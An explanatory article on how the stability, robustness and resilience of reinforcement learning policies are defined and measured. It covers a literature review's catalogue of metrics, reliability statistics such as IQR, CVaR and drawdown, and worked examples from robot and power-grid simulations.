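# Measuring the Stability, Robustness and Resilience of Reinforcement Learning Systems

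## What do stability, robustness and resilience mean for a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program receives a number, called the reward, after each action, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Researchers have used the method to play Go and video games, control robots, and manage the flow of power on simulated electricity grids. Outside games, a good average score is rarely enough. A grid operator also wants to know whether the controller copes with a broken sensor and whether normal service comes back after a failure. Engineers call these qualities stability, robustness and resilience. Pullum (2022) reviewed 248 papers on the subject in *Review of Metrics to Measure the Stability, Robustness and Resilience* and found little agreement on what any of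 the three terms means.

### How reinforcement learning works

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory guide to reinforcement learning, defines the standard terms. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. An observation is the description of the state that the program receives, which may be incomplete. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. In most current work the policy is a neural network, which learns by having its parameters adjusted. Some policies always give the same action for the same observation, while others draw the action at random from a probability distribution.

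The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the documentation for a simulated robot in a public library of test tasks, gives a concrete case. The robot is a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. An action is three numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the three joints. The observation is 11 numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. It leaves out the robot's horizontal position by default, which encourages a gait that works the same way anywhere along the track. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds and brings this reward:

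reward = 1 for staying upright + forward speed (m/s) − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

An episode starts from an upright pose with small random offsets and runs for at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. It ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which usually means the robot has fallen.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Some researchers discount the rewards and use $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in an episode.

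Two policies can behave very differently and earn the same return. A hopper that moves at 1 metre per second for all 1,000 steps has a return of about 2,000, and so does one that moves at 3 metres per second and falls over at step 500. Nobody could tell from the return alone which hopper fell, and any measure computed only from returns has the same limitation.

Three more terms concern repetition. A training run is one complete training of a policy, from a network that knows nothing to a finished one. Training involves many random choices, such as the network's initial parameters and the robot's starting poses, and a number called the seed fixes them. The same code with a different seed usually produces a different policy, sometimes a much worse one. A rollout is one episode that a policy plays after learning has stopped. (Usage varies here too: OpenAI treats "rollout" and "episode" as synonyms.)

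### The learning process and the finished policy

Stability and robustness can describe either the training process or the policy it produces. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separates evaluation during training, which uses a curve of performance measured at regular intervals as the policy improves, from evaluation after learning, which uses scores from a set of rollouts of one fixed policy. Pullum similarly separates internal measures, which concern training, from external measures, which concern how the trained policy performs.

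Stable training does not guarantee a good policy, or vice versa. Performance may swing wildly during a training run that still yields an excellent policy, if somebody saved a copy at the right moment. Chan and colleagues note that unstable algorithms therefore need more frequent saving and testing, which costs money. A very smooth run, on the other hand, may settle on a hopper that stands still and collects its one point per step. Smooth training matters little to a customer who buys a finished controller, unless the controller will keep learning in use or need retraining later.

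### Stability

Chan and colleagues use "stability" for low variability within a training run, as when a policy improves steadily without sudden losses of skill. They use "reproducibility" for variation between training runs or between rollouts.

A policy can be stable and still perform badly. *Active Predicting Coding* (2022), a paper on robot control, introduces a score called relative stability, which measures how far a smoothed average of the rewards over the last 100 episodes lies from the best reward in that window. A score of zero is perfect. The paper warns that an agent stuck on a bad policy can also score well, and recommends reading the score alongside the average return.

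Pullum instead defines stability as a property of the learning algorithm, meaning that a small change in the training data should lead to a similar model. This definition suits training on a fixed dataset better than reinforcement learning, where the policy usually generates its own training data by acting. One different action early on can change all the data it collects afterwards.

Control engineers use "stability" to describe the closed loop formed by the policy and the robot. The hopper's observations determine its torques, the torques change its state, and the new state produces new observations. The closed loop is stable if its state returns to a target after a displacement, for instance if the torso swings back to upright after a nudge. Engineers sometimes prove this with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its target. This kind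 of stability is unrelated to how smoothly training went. It depends on the robot as well as the policy, so fitting a heavier foot may make the closed loop unstable even if the policy stays the same.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) takes another sense of stability from ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks. In this sense, a system is stable if its output stays consistent and its performance holds up when its input varies. The paper tests this on a program that manages a power grid by corrupting the program's measurements and counting how often it picks a different action. A controller that applied the same torques whatever its sensor readings would get a perfect score on that count, but the hopper would fall over. The count therefore needs a performance measure beside it, and the paper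 reports both. Many researchers would call this a test of robustness.

### Robustness

Most uses of "robustness" share the idea that performance holds up when conditions differ from those of training. The conditions specified for training are the nominal conditions, and a deliberate departure from them is a perturbation. For example, a tester might add noise to the hopper's observations, weaken its motors, change its mass or delay its actions. Definitions differ beyond this shared idea, and *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) opens its discussion with a collection of them to show the lack of consensus. One of the older definitions comes from Morimoto and Doya, who wanted reinforcement learning to account for disturbances to the input and for errors in the model of the system, such as differences between a simulator and a real robot.

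The disagreement with the largest practical effect is over whether to score a policy by its average return across perturbations or by its worst. Suppose a tester runs hoppers from two labs on three floor surfaces. Hopper A has returns of 90, 90 and 30, and hopper B has 65 on all three. A has the higher average, 70 against 65, but B has a much higher minimum, 65 against 30, so both labs could truthfully claim that their robot is more robust.

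The word "robustness" alone doesn't tell a reader whether a number is an average or a worst case, and a single paper can use both. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examines groups of policies that work together, such as robot hands or the controllers of a traffic network. It defines robustness as the expected return averaged over a distribution of perturbations, but for changes to the environment itself, such as different masses or velocities, it reports the worst of 50 sampled rollouts. Both choices are defensible, because an average suits everyday variation that the designer can describe statistically, and a worst case suits an attacker or an accident that must never happen.

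In control engineering, robustness often refers to a margin, meaning how far the system can drift from its model, for instance in the strength of its response or in its delay, before the closed loop becomes unstable. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman, 2018) used a simple linear control problem to show that a policy learned from incomplete observations can have poor margins. It proposed adding random disturbances to the system's input during training. Larger disturbances made the policy more robust but somewhat reduced its performance. A margin is useful because it measures distance from failure. Returns under nominal conditions do not, since a policy can perform very well even when a slight change in the system would make it unstable.

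Pullum distinguishes robustness from stability in another way. She treats robustness as a property of the trained model, which one can measure by its loss (its error) across all datasets, and stability as how much that loss varies. A model that performs equally badly on every dataset would then be stable but not robust.

### Resilience

Resilience, when the word is used carefully, describes what happens after performance has been lost. Li and colleagues explain it with a city's power grid. Sensor noise and small swings in demand are constant, and a robust grid keeps working despite them. An earthquake may black out the city whatever the controller does. In that case, robustness describes how much service remains during the event, and resilience describes how well the grid returns to normal afterward. They measure resilience by starting an episode from a disturbed state and adding no further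 disturbance.

A policy can have one of these qualities without the other. Li and colleagues describe policies that recover well from many odd starting positions but fail under persistent noise, because small errors keep distorting their choice of action. They describe others that work reliably under continuous noise but cannot recover from an unusual state, often because their training included few such states.

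A test can easily miss resilience entirely. For example, a hopper episode ends by default when the robot falls, so a standard rollout can show the robot recovering from a stumble but not getting up after a fall, unless the user switches this rule off.

Many papers treat resilience as a synonym of robustness. Pullum found this throughout the literature, and Li and colleagues list several multi-agent papers that either use the words interchangeably or apply the label "resilient" to methods from robust reinforcement learning. Tjhay and colleagues define robustness as maintained performance and resilience as the ability to prepare for, adapt to and recover from change, but in their robustness results they describe a good score under attack as showing "the AI agent's resilience to its perturbations".

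### What a complete claim contains

A claim that a policy is stable, robust or resilient has to define the term, because the word alone does not settle what is meant. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, made this point about engineered and biological systems in general. They apply "robust" to a property of a system, and only with respect to particular perturbations. A formal claim therefore has to specify the system, the property, the perturbations and how to measure whether the property stays the same. The same system can be robust in one respect and fragile in another. In experiments by Li and colleagues, for example, policies that withstood noise on every agent's actions could still fail when noise was added to a single agent's observations.

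Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, reach a similar structure for machine learning, and add an explicit tolerance. Their definition has a target (what should stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (how far it may change) and a tolerance (how much movement in the target is acceptable). In symbols, the target $T$ is robust to the modifier $M$ if

$$d(T,\; T \mid do(M=m)) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in the domain,}$$

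where $d$ is a distance, $do(M=m)$ means that somebody sets the modifier to the value $m$, and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. The words "for every" make this a worst-case definition. Li and colleagues' average would not satisfy it, since a good average can coexist with a terrible result for one value of $m$.

Together, these ideas suggest that a complete claim states the property, the object measured, the perturbation, the quantity and the reference level. This form also works for stability and resilience. If a claim about steady training involves no perturbation, it should state that conditions were nominal. A claim about resilience needs a disturbance that ends and a quantity such as the time to recover.

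Tjhay and colleagues provide a good claim to practise on. They write that their grid-management program "performs well" when a random process corrupts its measurements. Their paper contains what a reader needs to be more exact:

*Over 35 episodes on a simulated 14-bus grid, one already trained agent kept the grid running, on average, for about 95% as many steps as it did with clean data, when each step carried a 20% chance of a new missing or false measurement.*

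| Part | In the restated claim | What it could have been instead |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Keeping the grid from failing | Total reward, or reward per action taken |
| Object measured | One trained agent running the simulated grid | The learning algorithm, over many training runs |
| Perturbation | 20% chance per step of a new random fault in the data | A deliberate attack that changes values by up to 10% |
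| Quantity | Mean number of steps survived | The shortest survival in any episode |
| Reference level | The same agent with clean data (100%) | A minimum that the grid operator sets |

The 95% figure applies only to random faults. When Tjhay and colleagues trained a second program to choose the timing and type of each corruption, survival time, total reward and reward per action all fell below 30% of their normal values. Even under random faults, the agent took more actions to collect the same reward, which survival time does not measure. Tjhay and colleagues provide a baseline for comparison but leave to future work the question of what level would be safe enough for real operation.

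### What a mean can hide

Even the restated claim leaves open how the lost survival time is spread across episodes. An average survival of 95% could mean that every episode ended slightly early, or that the grid collapsed at once in two of 35 episodes and ran as long as before in the other 33 (an average of 94%). The choice of statistic matters because an operator would care a great deal about the difference.

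If ten rollouts of a policy have returns of 100, 98, 97, 95, 94, 93, 92, 90, 40 and 10, the mean is 80.9, although no rollout came close to that value. The median, halfway between the two middle values, is 93.5. It describes a typical rollout well but gives no information about the two bad ones.

The interquartile range (IQR) measures spread as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Here those are 90.5 and 96.5, so the IQR is 6. (Another common way to compute percentiles gives 7.) Chan and colleagues prefer the IQR to the standard deviation because returns in reinforcement learning rarely follow a bell curve. During training they often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the final level. The ten returns here have a standard deviation of about 30, so "mean plus or minus one standard deviation" would run from about 50 to 111, even though no return falls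 between 50 and 89 and the best return is below 111.

But the IQR ignores both tails by design. If the two bad rollouts had returned 0 instead of 40 and 10, neither the median nor the IQR would have moved. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Chan and colleagues borrow from finance, covers this gap. It is the mean of the worst stated fraction of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right],$$

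where $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)$ is the value that cuts off the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of the outcomes. For the worst 20% of the ten returns it is the mean of 40 and 10, which is 25. The fraction has to appear next to the number, because the worst 10% gives 10 and the worst 50% gives 65. CVaR is also a fragile estimate in small samples. The figure of 25 rests on two rollouts, and if the 40 had been a 90, it would have doubled to 50.

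How to interpret all four statistics still depends on what the ten numbers are. If they come from ten rollouts of one policy, that policy does badly about one time in five, and whoever uses the robot will encounter those failures. If they are the final scores of ten training runs with different seeds, eight runs produced a good policy and two did not. The developer can discard the two failures and ship one of the others. The CVaR is 25 in both cases, but in the second it describes the worst training runs, and the robot that reaches the customer may work well.

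## What have published studies measured?

The broadest review of the metrics researchers have used for stability, robustness and resilience in reinforcement learning appears to be by Pullum, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. She catalogued the metrics and turned the catalogue into a tool for choosing among them. Her 2022 preprint contains the full tables, and a shorter version she published in a conference proceedings in 2023 corrects some of the numbers.

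### How Pullum selected the papers

Pullum searched an open archive of preprints and two subscription databases, Scopus and Web of Science. Each search combined "reinforcement learning" with a word for stability, robustness or resilience and a word for measurement. For robustness, a record had to contain "reinforcement learning", any word beginning with "robust", and at least one of six measurement words, such as "metric", "score" or "index". She set no limits on date or language and finished searching by 31 October 2020. The searches returned 16,015 records. Removing irrelevant records left 699, and removing duplicates left 580. She then dropped whole volumes of conference proceedings whose relevant papers she already had, which left 546. Finally, she excluded papers that were not about reinforcement learning or the behaviour in question, and papers with neither a metric nor any theory.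 That left 248 papers from 2002 to 2020, of which 76 were about stability, 169 about robustness and 3 about resilience.

These numbers depend heavily on which words researchers chose. For example, a paper on how a humanoid robot recovers from a push counts under stability, but it could just as well count under resilience. Research on recovery may therefore have been more common than the figure of three suggests. On the other hand, two of the three resilience papers are odd fits for that category. One used a learning system to estimate resilience indicators in flight-simulator training, so it apparently did not test the resilience of the learning system itself. Another counted how many hostile actions it took to cause an error, which many people would call a measure of robustness.

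The search also found papers that use these words in unrelated senses. One of the stability papers is about choosing routes through a wireless network according to the stability of its nodes. Three of the robustness papers prove that a method is "doubly robust", which in statistics means that its estimates remain accurate if either of two underlying models is correct.

The papers cover 53 application domains, including sheep herding and fish behaviour. Robotics is the largest, with 44 of 268 entries. One paper can belong to several categories, so entries outnumber papers here and in most of the counts below. Most papers did not identify the type of learning algorithm, which makes their results harder to reproduce.

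### Internal, external and theoretical approaches

Pullum counted internal measures of training, external measures of performance, and theoretical approaches, which prove something mathematically. For the one-legged hopper, an internal measure might be how much the average return fluctuates during training. An external measure might be the share of rollouts that the robot completes without falling. A theoretical approach might prove that the robot always returns to upright if it starts within a certain angle of vertical.

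| | Stability | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the review | 76 | 169 | 3 |
| Papers with internal measures | 14 | 69 | 0 |
| Papers with external measures | 36 | 103 | 3 |
| Papers with theoretical approaches | 44 | 35 | 0 |

Of the 85 internal entries, 75 use a reward or score. This is unsurprising, since training already produces rewards. These entries measure different things, including the average reward, its variance, the time taken to reach a threshold and the length of episodes. Suppose two simulated hopping robots first reach a return of 2,000 at the same point in training, one after steady improvement and the other after several collapses. They would have the same time to threshold, but a measure of variance would distinguish them.

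The other ten internal entries include the convergence rate, policy entropy (how random the policy's choices are) and changes in the controller's weights. The last two can show that a policy is still changing after its return has levelled off. Pullum cites a 2009 paper on this problem, in which Abdallah argues that overall performance is a poor way to check whether a group of learning agents has settled.

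External measures are much more varied. The 147 entries fall into 27 categories, 18 of which contain a single paper. The largest category, with 39 entries, covers variation in whatever performance measure the researchers used. Error, failure and success rates account for 28 entries, and errors in tracking or estimation for 23. The categories with one paper include voltage violations on a power network, the time gap between vehicles, and hours of operation with some maintenance. Some of this variety is reasonable, because measures such as voltage are relevant only to certain applications. However, nobody can use these measures to tell whether a grid controller is more robust than a traffic controller.

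On the theoretical side, 50 of 82 entries use Lyapunov theory to prove stability, 35 of them in papers on stability and 15 in papers on robustness. Another 10 entries prove convergence to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player in a game can do better by being the only one to change strategy. Eight more give bounds on quantities such as errors or the expected return.

### Robust to what?

Pullum also recorded what each system was supposed to withstand, which she calls the objective. Among the quantitative papers, the most common objective was a change in the operating environment, accounting for 41 of 204 entries. Disturbances and uncertainty in the environment, such as noisy sensors, accounted for 35. Adversarial attack accounted for only 14, although the word "adversarial" appears in 61 of the 248 papers.

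Another 35 of the 204 entries are for papers that did not specifically state an objective. Pullum's reference lists show that 21 of these are stability papers, which is half of all the stability papers with a quantitative approach. The omission is less serious for them, because steady training under nominal conditions is a meaningful claim even without a perturbation. The other 14 are robustness papers, for which the omission is harder to excuse, but they are a small minority of the 160 robustness papers with a quantitative approach.

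Unstated objectives were more common in theoretical work, where 42 of 77 entries give none. Pullum suggests that the use of Lyapunov theory implies an objective, to prove that the system is stable. That is fair, but a reader still needs to know whether the proof covers only the system as modelled or also a range of errors in the model.

### Choosing a metric with the decision tree

Pullum turned her tables into a decision tree. The user first picks a behaviour, then an application domain, then an objective. The next level divides the available metrics into external, internal and theoretical ones, and the last level lists the metrics.

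Her example is a control system that will face changes in its operating environment. The user selects robustness and then general control. In the preprint, this brings up five quantitative and four theoretical objectives, and the user selects changes in the operational environment. The tree suggests the following:

- blood glucose response
- Lyapunov stability theory
- the size of the stability region
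- value-based guarantees, which are mathematical guarantees about the expected return

Pullum notes that blood glucose response does not apply to this control system and recommends any or all of the other suggestions. The 2023 version of the review lists the objective as "Dynamic Environment" and adds error bounds to the suggestions, but still includes blood glucose.

The irrelevant suggestion comes from how she filed one paper. The tree has a separate domain for medical control and medication, but she filed the paper that measured blood glucose under general control. This branch has so few papers that filing one differently can greatly affect the suggestions. According to the preprint's tables, only three papers in general control have a matching theoretical objective, and the glucose paper is the only one of them with a quantitative robustness measure. All the suggestions in the example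 can be traced to those three papers.

The tree is therefore best used as an index of what other researchers have tried. It doesn't rank its suggestions, and they are not interchangeable. The size of a stability region measures how far a disturbance can push the system before it fails to recover, whereas a bound on the expected return shows how much reward the system could lose. An engineer has to decide which of these matters. It also makes sense to check the same objective in other domains, because a good test for a changing environment in robotics may also suit a chemical plant, where the tree would not suggest it.

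### Weaknesses of the review

Some totals in the preprint disagree. The text gives 43 theoretical papers on stability, 68 robustness papers with internal measures and 141 entries for external measures, while the tables give 44, 69 and 142. Pullum corrected the last two discrepancies in 2023 but kept the 43. Both versions give the number of robustness papers as 169 in some places and 170 in others. The row for theoretical papers without a stated objective has a total of 42 but lists 45 references.

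The reference list also contains duplicates. A paper on controlling a nuclear steam supply system appears three times under different numbers, and all three count towards the 50 Lyapunov entries. Two other stability papers each appear twice. These errors are too small to affect the overall pattern (without the duplicates, Lyapunov theory would have 48 entries), but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

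A larger problem is that Pullum's definition of stability does not fit many of the papers she counted. Her definition concerns the learning algorithm, but 35 of the entries under stability use Lyapunov theory, which concerns the controlled system. The 76 stability papers therefore cover two separate subjects, so their number does not measure the amount of research on steady training.

The review counts how often researchers used a metric but does not test whether the metric is valid. Reward may dominate the internal measures simply because it is convenient. To test a metric's validity, researchers have to change the property it is meant to measure and check that the score changes too, and that it adds information to simpler scores.

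*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) attempts to measure stability and resilience in robots and simulated agents directed by language models. When the researchers reworded instructions without changing their meaning, the instability score rose to 0.32, mainly because the agents generated different actions. A separate score distinguished episodes by how much recovery they required. The researchers conclude that their metrics measure properties that success rate, safety and task completion do not. The results are useful evidence that the scores respond to what they are meant to measure, but a different study would be needed to establish that they predict failures in real use.

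### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

No later review appears to have repeated Pullum's count, so it is unclear whether, for instance, the share of reward-based measures has fallen since 2020. The newer reviews address different questions and cover different sets of papers, but they indicate that the problems she found mostly remain.

Researchers still commonly criticise evaluation for depending on reward. *Systematic analysis and optimization research on reinforcement learning evaluation metrics* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises reliance on a single metric and proposes five groups of measures: performance, learning process, policy, robustness and efficiency. *Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Nkhumise, 2026) compares algorithms on exploration, robustness and long-term consequences, arguing that results based on reward are inconsistent across benchmarks. Both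 papers propose better practice, so they are evidence that some researchers are dissatisfied with reward, but not that the field in general has moved away from it.

External measures still vary widely between studies. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists both the diversity of metrics and the lack of significance tests among the causes of misleading results. Metrics differ even within the narrow field of robots that steer instruments through blood vessels. A table in the review *Advancements and challenges in autonomous endovascular interventional robotics* compares studies on success rate, operation time and contact force. One study reports average times of 52 and 172 seconds in physical models of two vessels, while another reports about 37 and 34 steps in a virtual environment, so the table doesn't show which system was faster.

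Lyapunov theory remains prominent. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes Lyapunov functions as the most common way to guarantee stability in control theory, and barrier functions as the equivalent for keeping a system within its constraints. It also notes that reinforcement learning lacks the closed-loop guarantees of conventional control. The prominence of Lyapunov theory in Pullum's count therefore does not show that learned policies usually come with a proof of stability.

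Research on testing has grown considerably since Pullum's cut-off. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) reviews 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025, 57% of them from 2023 and 2024. The studies concentrate on robustness and safety in single-agent systems. The review reports that researchers often validate their tests only on simple tasks, and that test oracles, the rules that decide whether a system has passed, are underdeveloped. The lack of well-developed oracles is closely related to the missing objectives in Pullum's tables, because testers need a definition of failure before they can count failures.

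Some newer work also judges the quality of the methods, which Pullum did not attempt. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, identifies 11 recurring mistakes in how researchers model the environment and train, evaluate and deploy the agent. Pullum's security category had only three papers, so this part of the field has expanded.

The measurement of resilience has probably changed the most. Pullum put only three papers in this category, none of them theoretical. Since 2025, Li et al. and Tjhay et al. have both measured resilience separately from robustness. Tjhay et al. include the number of episodes a system takes to decline and recover.

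## How is the stability of training measured?

Most of the internal measures that Pullum found use rewards, but a learning curve can be unstable in several ways. It can jitter around a rising trend, decline slowly after a good start, or look completely different in a repeat run. Chan and colleagues at Google designed seven measures to distinguish these problems. Three measure changes within one training run, two measure differences between runs, and two measure differences between rollouts of a finished policy. In each group, they use the IQR for spread and CVaR for the bad outcomes that the IQR leaves out.

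### Changes within a training run

Suppose somebody evaluates a policy eight times during training and gets these returns:

| Evaluation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 10 | 50 | 90 | 75 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 80 |
| Change since last evaluation | | +40 | +40 | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 | +50 |
| Distance below best so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 10 |

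Spread across time measures how unevenly performance changes. Steady improvement shouldn't count against an algorithm, so Chan and colleagues first remove the trend by replacing each return with its change since the previous evaluation. They then take the IQR of these changes within a sliding window. For example, with the whole run as one window, the IQR of the raw returns is 35 for both the run in the table and one that climbs from 10 to 80 in equal steps of 10. Once the trend is removed, the IQR is 55 for the uneven run and 0 for the steady one.

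Chan and colleagues justify taking differences to remove the trend by arguing that training curves behave like an accumulation of shocks, in which each gain or loss tends to persist. Their evidence is mixed, since a standard statistical test rejected the pure accumulation model for 72% of their untransformed Atari runs. Taking differences is still sensible because the researcher does not have to choose a trend line.

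A run that lost 10 points at every evaluation would also have a spread of 0, so the spread cannot distinguish steady progress from steady decline, but the two risk measures can. Short-term risk is the CVaR of the changes, each divided by the time between evaluations. In the table, the four lowest changes are all −15, so the short-term risk is −15 whether one takes the worst 10% of changes or the worst half.

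Long-term risk uses the drawdown, a quantity from finance that measures how far performance has fallen below its best level so far:

$$D_t = R_t - \max_{s \le t} R_s,$$

where $R_t$ is the performance at evaluation $t$. No single step in the table loses more than 15, yet the drawdown reaches −60 at the seventh evaluation. A developer who stopped training there would have a policy with a third of its peak return. The long-term risk is the CVaR of the drawdowns. For the worst quarter it is the mean of −60 and −45, or −52.5.

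### Differences between runs and between rollouts

Chan and colleagues measure spread across runs by taking the interquartile range (IQR) of the runs' performance at the same point in training. They smooth each run's curve first so that rapid fluctuations within a run don't inflate the spread. They measure risk across runs as the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the runs' final performance. For a finished policy, they apply the IQR and CVaR directly to the returns of its rollouts.

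The meaning of the spread across runs depends on what the experimenter varies. If only the seed changes, the spread reflects luck. If the learning rate or the software changes too, it also reflects sensitivity to those choices. Runs with the same seed can still differ. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes a run that collapsed on one model of graphics card, with an average return of about −32 over its last ten evaluations, while a run with the same seed on a newer card ended at about +158. In the same study, five of eight runs with identical code collapsed while the error on held-out data kept improving, so someone monitoring only that error would have missed the collapses.

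*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) measures spread as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns on the task. This range includes more of the bad runs than the IQR does. Tanaka and Mahmood trained each algorithm 100 times per task. On 21 simulated control tasks, the average spread was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC (four widely used learning algorithms). In experiments with ordinary image classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, the spread never exceeded 5%.

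The comparison has two limits. PPO trained for 10 million steps, SAC for 1 million and the other two for 500,000, so the percentages cover very different amounts of training. Tanaka and Mahmood also left out 27 of the 48 tasks because at least one algorithm scored below 200 out of 1,000 on each, even in its good runs. Failed runs tend to fail in the same way, so including those tasks would have made the weaker algorithms look consistent.

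### Settings that affect the measures

If performance has no regular cycles, the frequency of evaluation biases only one of the seven measures, long-term risk. Suppose the developer in the example had evaluated the policy half as often. The odd-numbered evaluations give 10, 90, 60 and 30, with a largest drawdown of 60. The even-numbered ones give 50, 75, 45 and 80, with a largest drawdown of 30, because they miss the peak and the trough. The short-term risk is the same in both cases, because a loss of 30 over two of the original intervals is still 15 per interval. Evaluating less often makes estimates of the other measures noisier but does not bias them.

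Chan and colleagues list several other settings that researchers must report and keep the same across experiments:

- the length of the training runs
- the size of the sliding window
- the strength of the smoothing
- the number of rollouts per evaluation
- the parameters of the environment and the random seeds
- whether the scores come from training episodes or from separate tests

The last item matters because a policy often takes random exploratory actions during training, which can lower its return.

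They also recommend reporting separate results for the beginning, middle and end of training, since a policy may behave very differently early in training than near the end. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this advice. It uses 30 seeds for each method and task, and separates an early phase with no consistent improvement from the later phase in which the policy learns.

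Scale also affects these measures, because an algorithm with returns in the thousands will usually fluctuate more than one with returns in the tens. Chan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the training measures by each algorithm's own range, from its starting performance to its 95th percentile. In the example, the range is 76.5, so the largest drawdown is 78% of it. This correction is reasonable for algorithms that learn something, but if an algorithm barely improves, its range is tiny and trivial fluctuations look large. With Tanaka and Mahmood's fixed task range, an algorithm that never learns will instead have a spread close to zero. In both cases, the reader also needs to know the typical return.

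### The 2019 experiments

Chan and colleagues first tested five algorithms for continuous control: REINFORCE, DDPG, PPO, TD3 and SAC. They describe seven simulated robot tasks but list six, including a two-legged walker and a humanoid. They trained each algorithm 30 times per task, for two million steps each time, and evaluated it every 1,000 steps. They then tested the last policy from each run on 30 rollouts. To combine results across tasks, they ranked the algorithms on each task and averaged the ranks.

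SAC and TD3 had the best median performance and were about equal. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training, a difference that median performance alone would not show. After training, both ranked relatively poorly for consistency between rollouts, despite their high returns. On most tasks, SAC's spread across runs was the same as TD3's or smaller, but on HalfCheetah, a running robot task, it was slightly larger.

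The second experiment used existing data on four variants of DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari games. The data covered 60 games, with five training runs per game and about 200 million frames per run. The Rainbow variant had significantly better median performance than the IQN variant, but IQN was better on many of the reliability measures, in some cases significantly.

These results show that the algorithm with the best median performance is not always the most reliable. They are weaker evidence about which algorithm to choose today. Chan and colleagues tuned the settings for the robot tasks to maximise final performance, and tuning for reliability might have changed the ranking. Average ranks also don't show how large the differences are. Each Atari game had only five runs, so the worst 20% of runs for a game is a single run.

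### Relative stability

Seven measures are a lot to report, and some researchers prefer a single score. The relative stability score from *Active Predicting Coding* uses the last $K$ episodes of training:

$$RS = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\frac{\bar{W}_i - \max(W)}{\max(W)}\right|$$

Here $W$ is the set of returns from those episodes, $\bar{W}_i$ is the rolling average of the 100 returns before episode $i$, and $K$ is 100. Lower scores are better. The rolling average smooths out short collapses, so the score mostly measures the gap between the typical episode and the best one, and a single lucky episode can make it worse.

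Ororbia and Mali warn that a poor policy can get a good stability score, and their results include an example. On HalfCheetah, a method called HER had the best relative stability, 0.046, but an average return of 869. Ororbia and Mali's method scored 0.088, with an average return of 5,758. Reporting the average return as well, as they advise, solves this problem.

The denominator is still a problem, because the score is undefined if the best return is zero. If the best return is negative, a better policy can easily get a worse score. Suppose one agent averages −60 with a best episode of −30, and another averages −9 with a best episode of −2. The second agent has much higher returns and stays closer to its best, but its score is worse, at 3.5 compared with 1 for the first agent.

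Something like this seems to have happened on Reacher, a task in which a robot arm must touch a target. All four methods had negative average returns on it. TD3 had by far the worst average return, −61.7, but the best relative stability, 2.1. A method called LOGO had the highest average return, −7.6, but a relative stability of 15.0. A score that large suggests LOGO's best episode had a return within about half a point of zero, which makes the ratio very large. Adding the same constant to every return would change all these scores without changing any behaviour. Dividing by the distance between two fixed reference returns, as in a normalised score, would avoid this.

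### Disturbing the training process

All the measures so far describe training under normal conditions, where a run may look smooth only because nothing has gone wrong. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately disturb training and measure the response. In one test, 30% of the way through training, they multiply the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by ten for ten steps. PPO, SAC and TD3 had similar returns on HalfCheetah before the disturbance, but PPO then collapsed and did not recover, while SAC and TD3 continued to learn.

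The collapse time is the first step at which performance falls more than two standard deviations below its pre-disturbance level and stays there for 100 steps. The recovery rate is the share of the lost performance that the run regains by the end. If performance falls from 80 to 30 and ends at 70, the run has regained 40 of the 50 points it lost, so the recovery rate is 0.8.

An algorithm that was already erratic can lose more performance before the fall counts as a collapse. With an earlier average of 80 and a standard deviation of 3, a lasting fall to 50 counts as a collapse, but with a standard deviation of 20 it does not, because the threshold is 40. Zhang and colleagues report that runs often recovered from early disturbances, while late ones frequently caused permanent collapse. Some of that difference may arise because runs disturbed late had less training left in which to recover.

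### Training language models

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to improve the reasoning of large language models. The policy is the model, each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and the model usually gets one reward per answer, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team estimate that their experiments took five to six GPU hours per update. At that rate, 30 runs of 1,000 updates each would take at least 150,000 GPU hours, so engineers rely much more on signals from inside a single run. Zheng and colleagues, for example, define stable training as steady improvement in reward and test scores, together with smooth change in the model's internal state.

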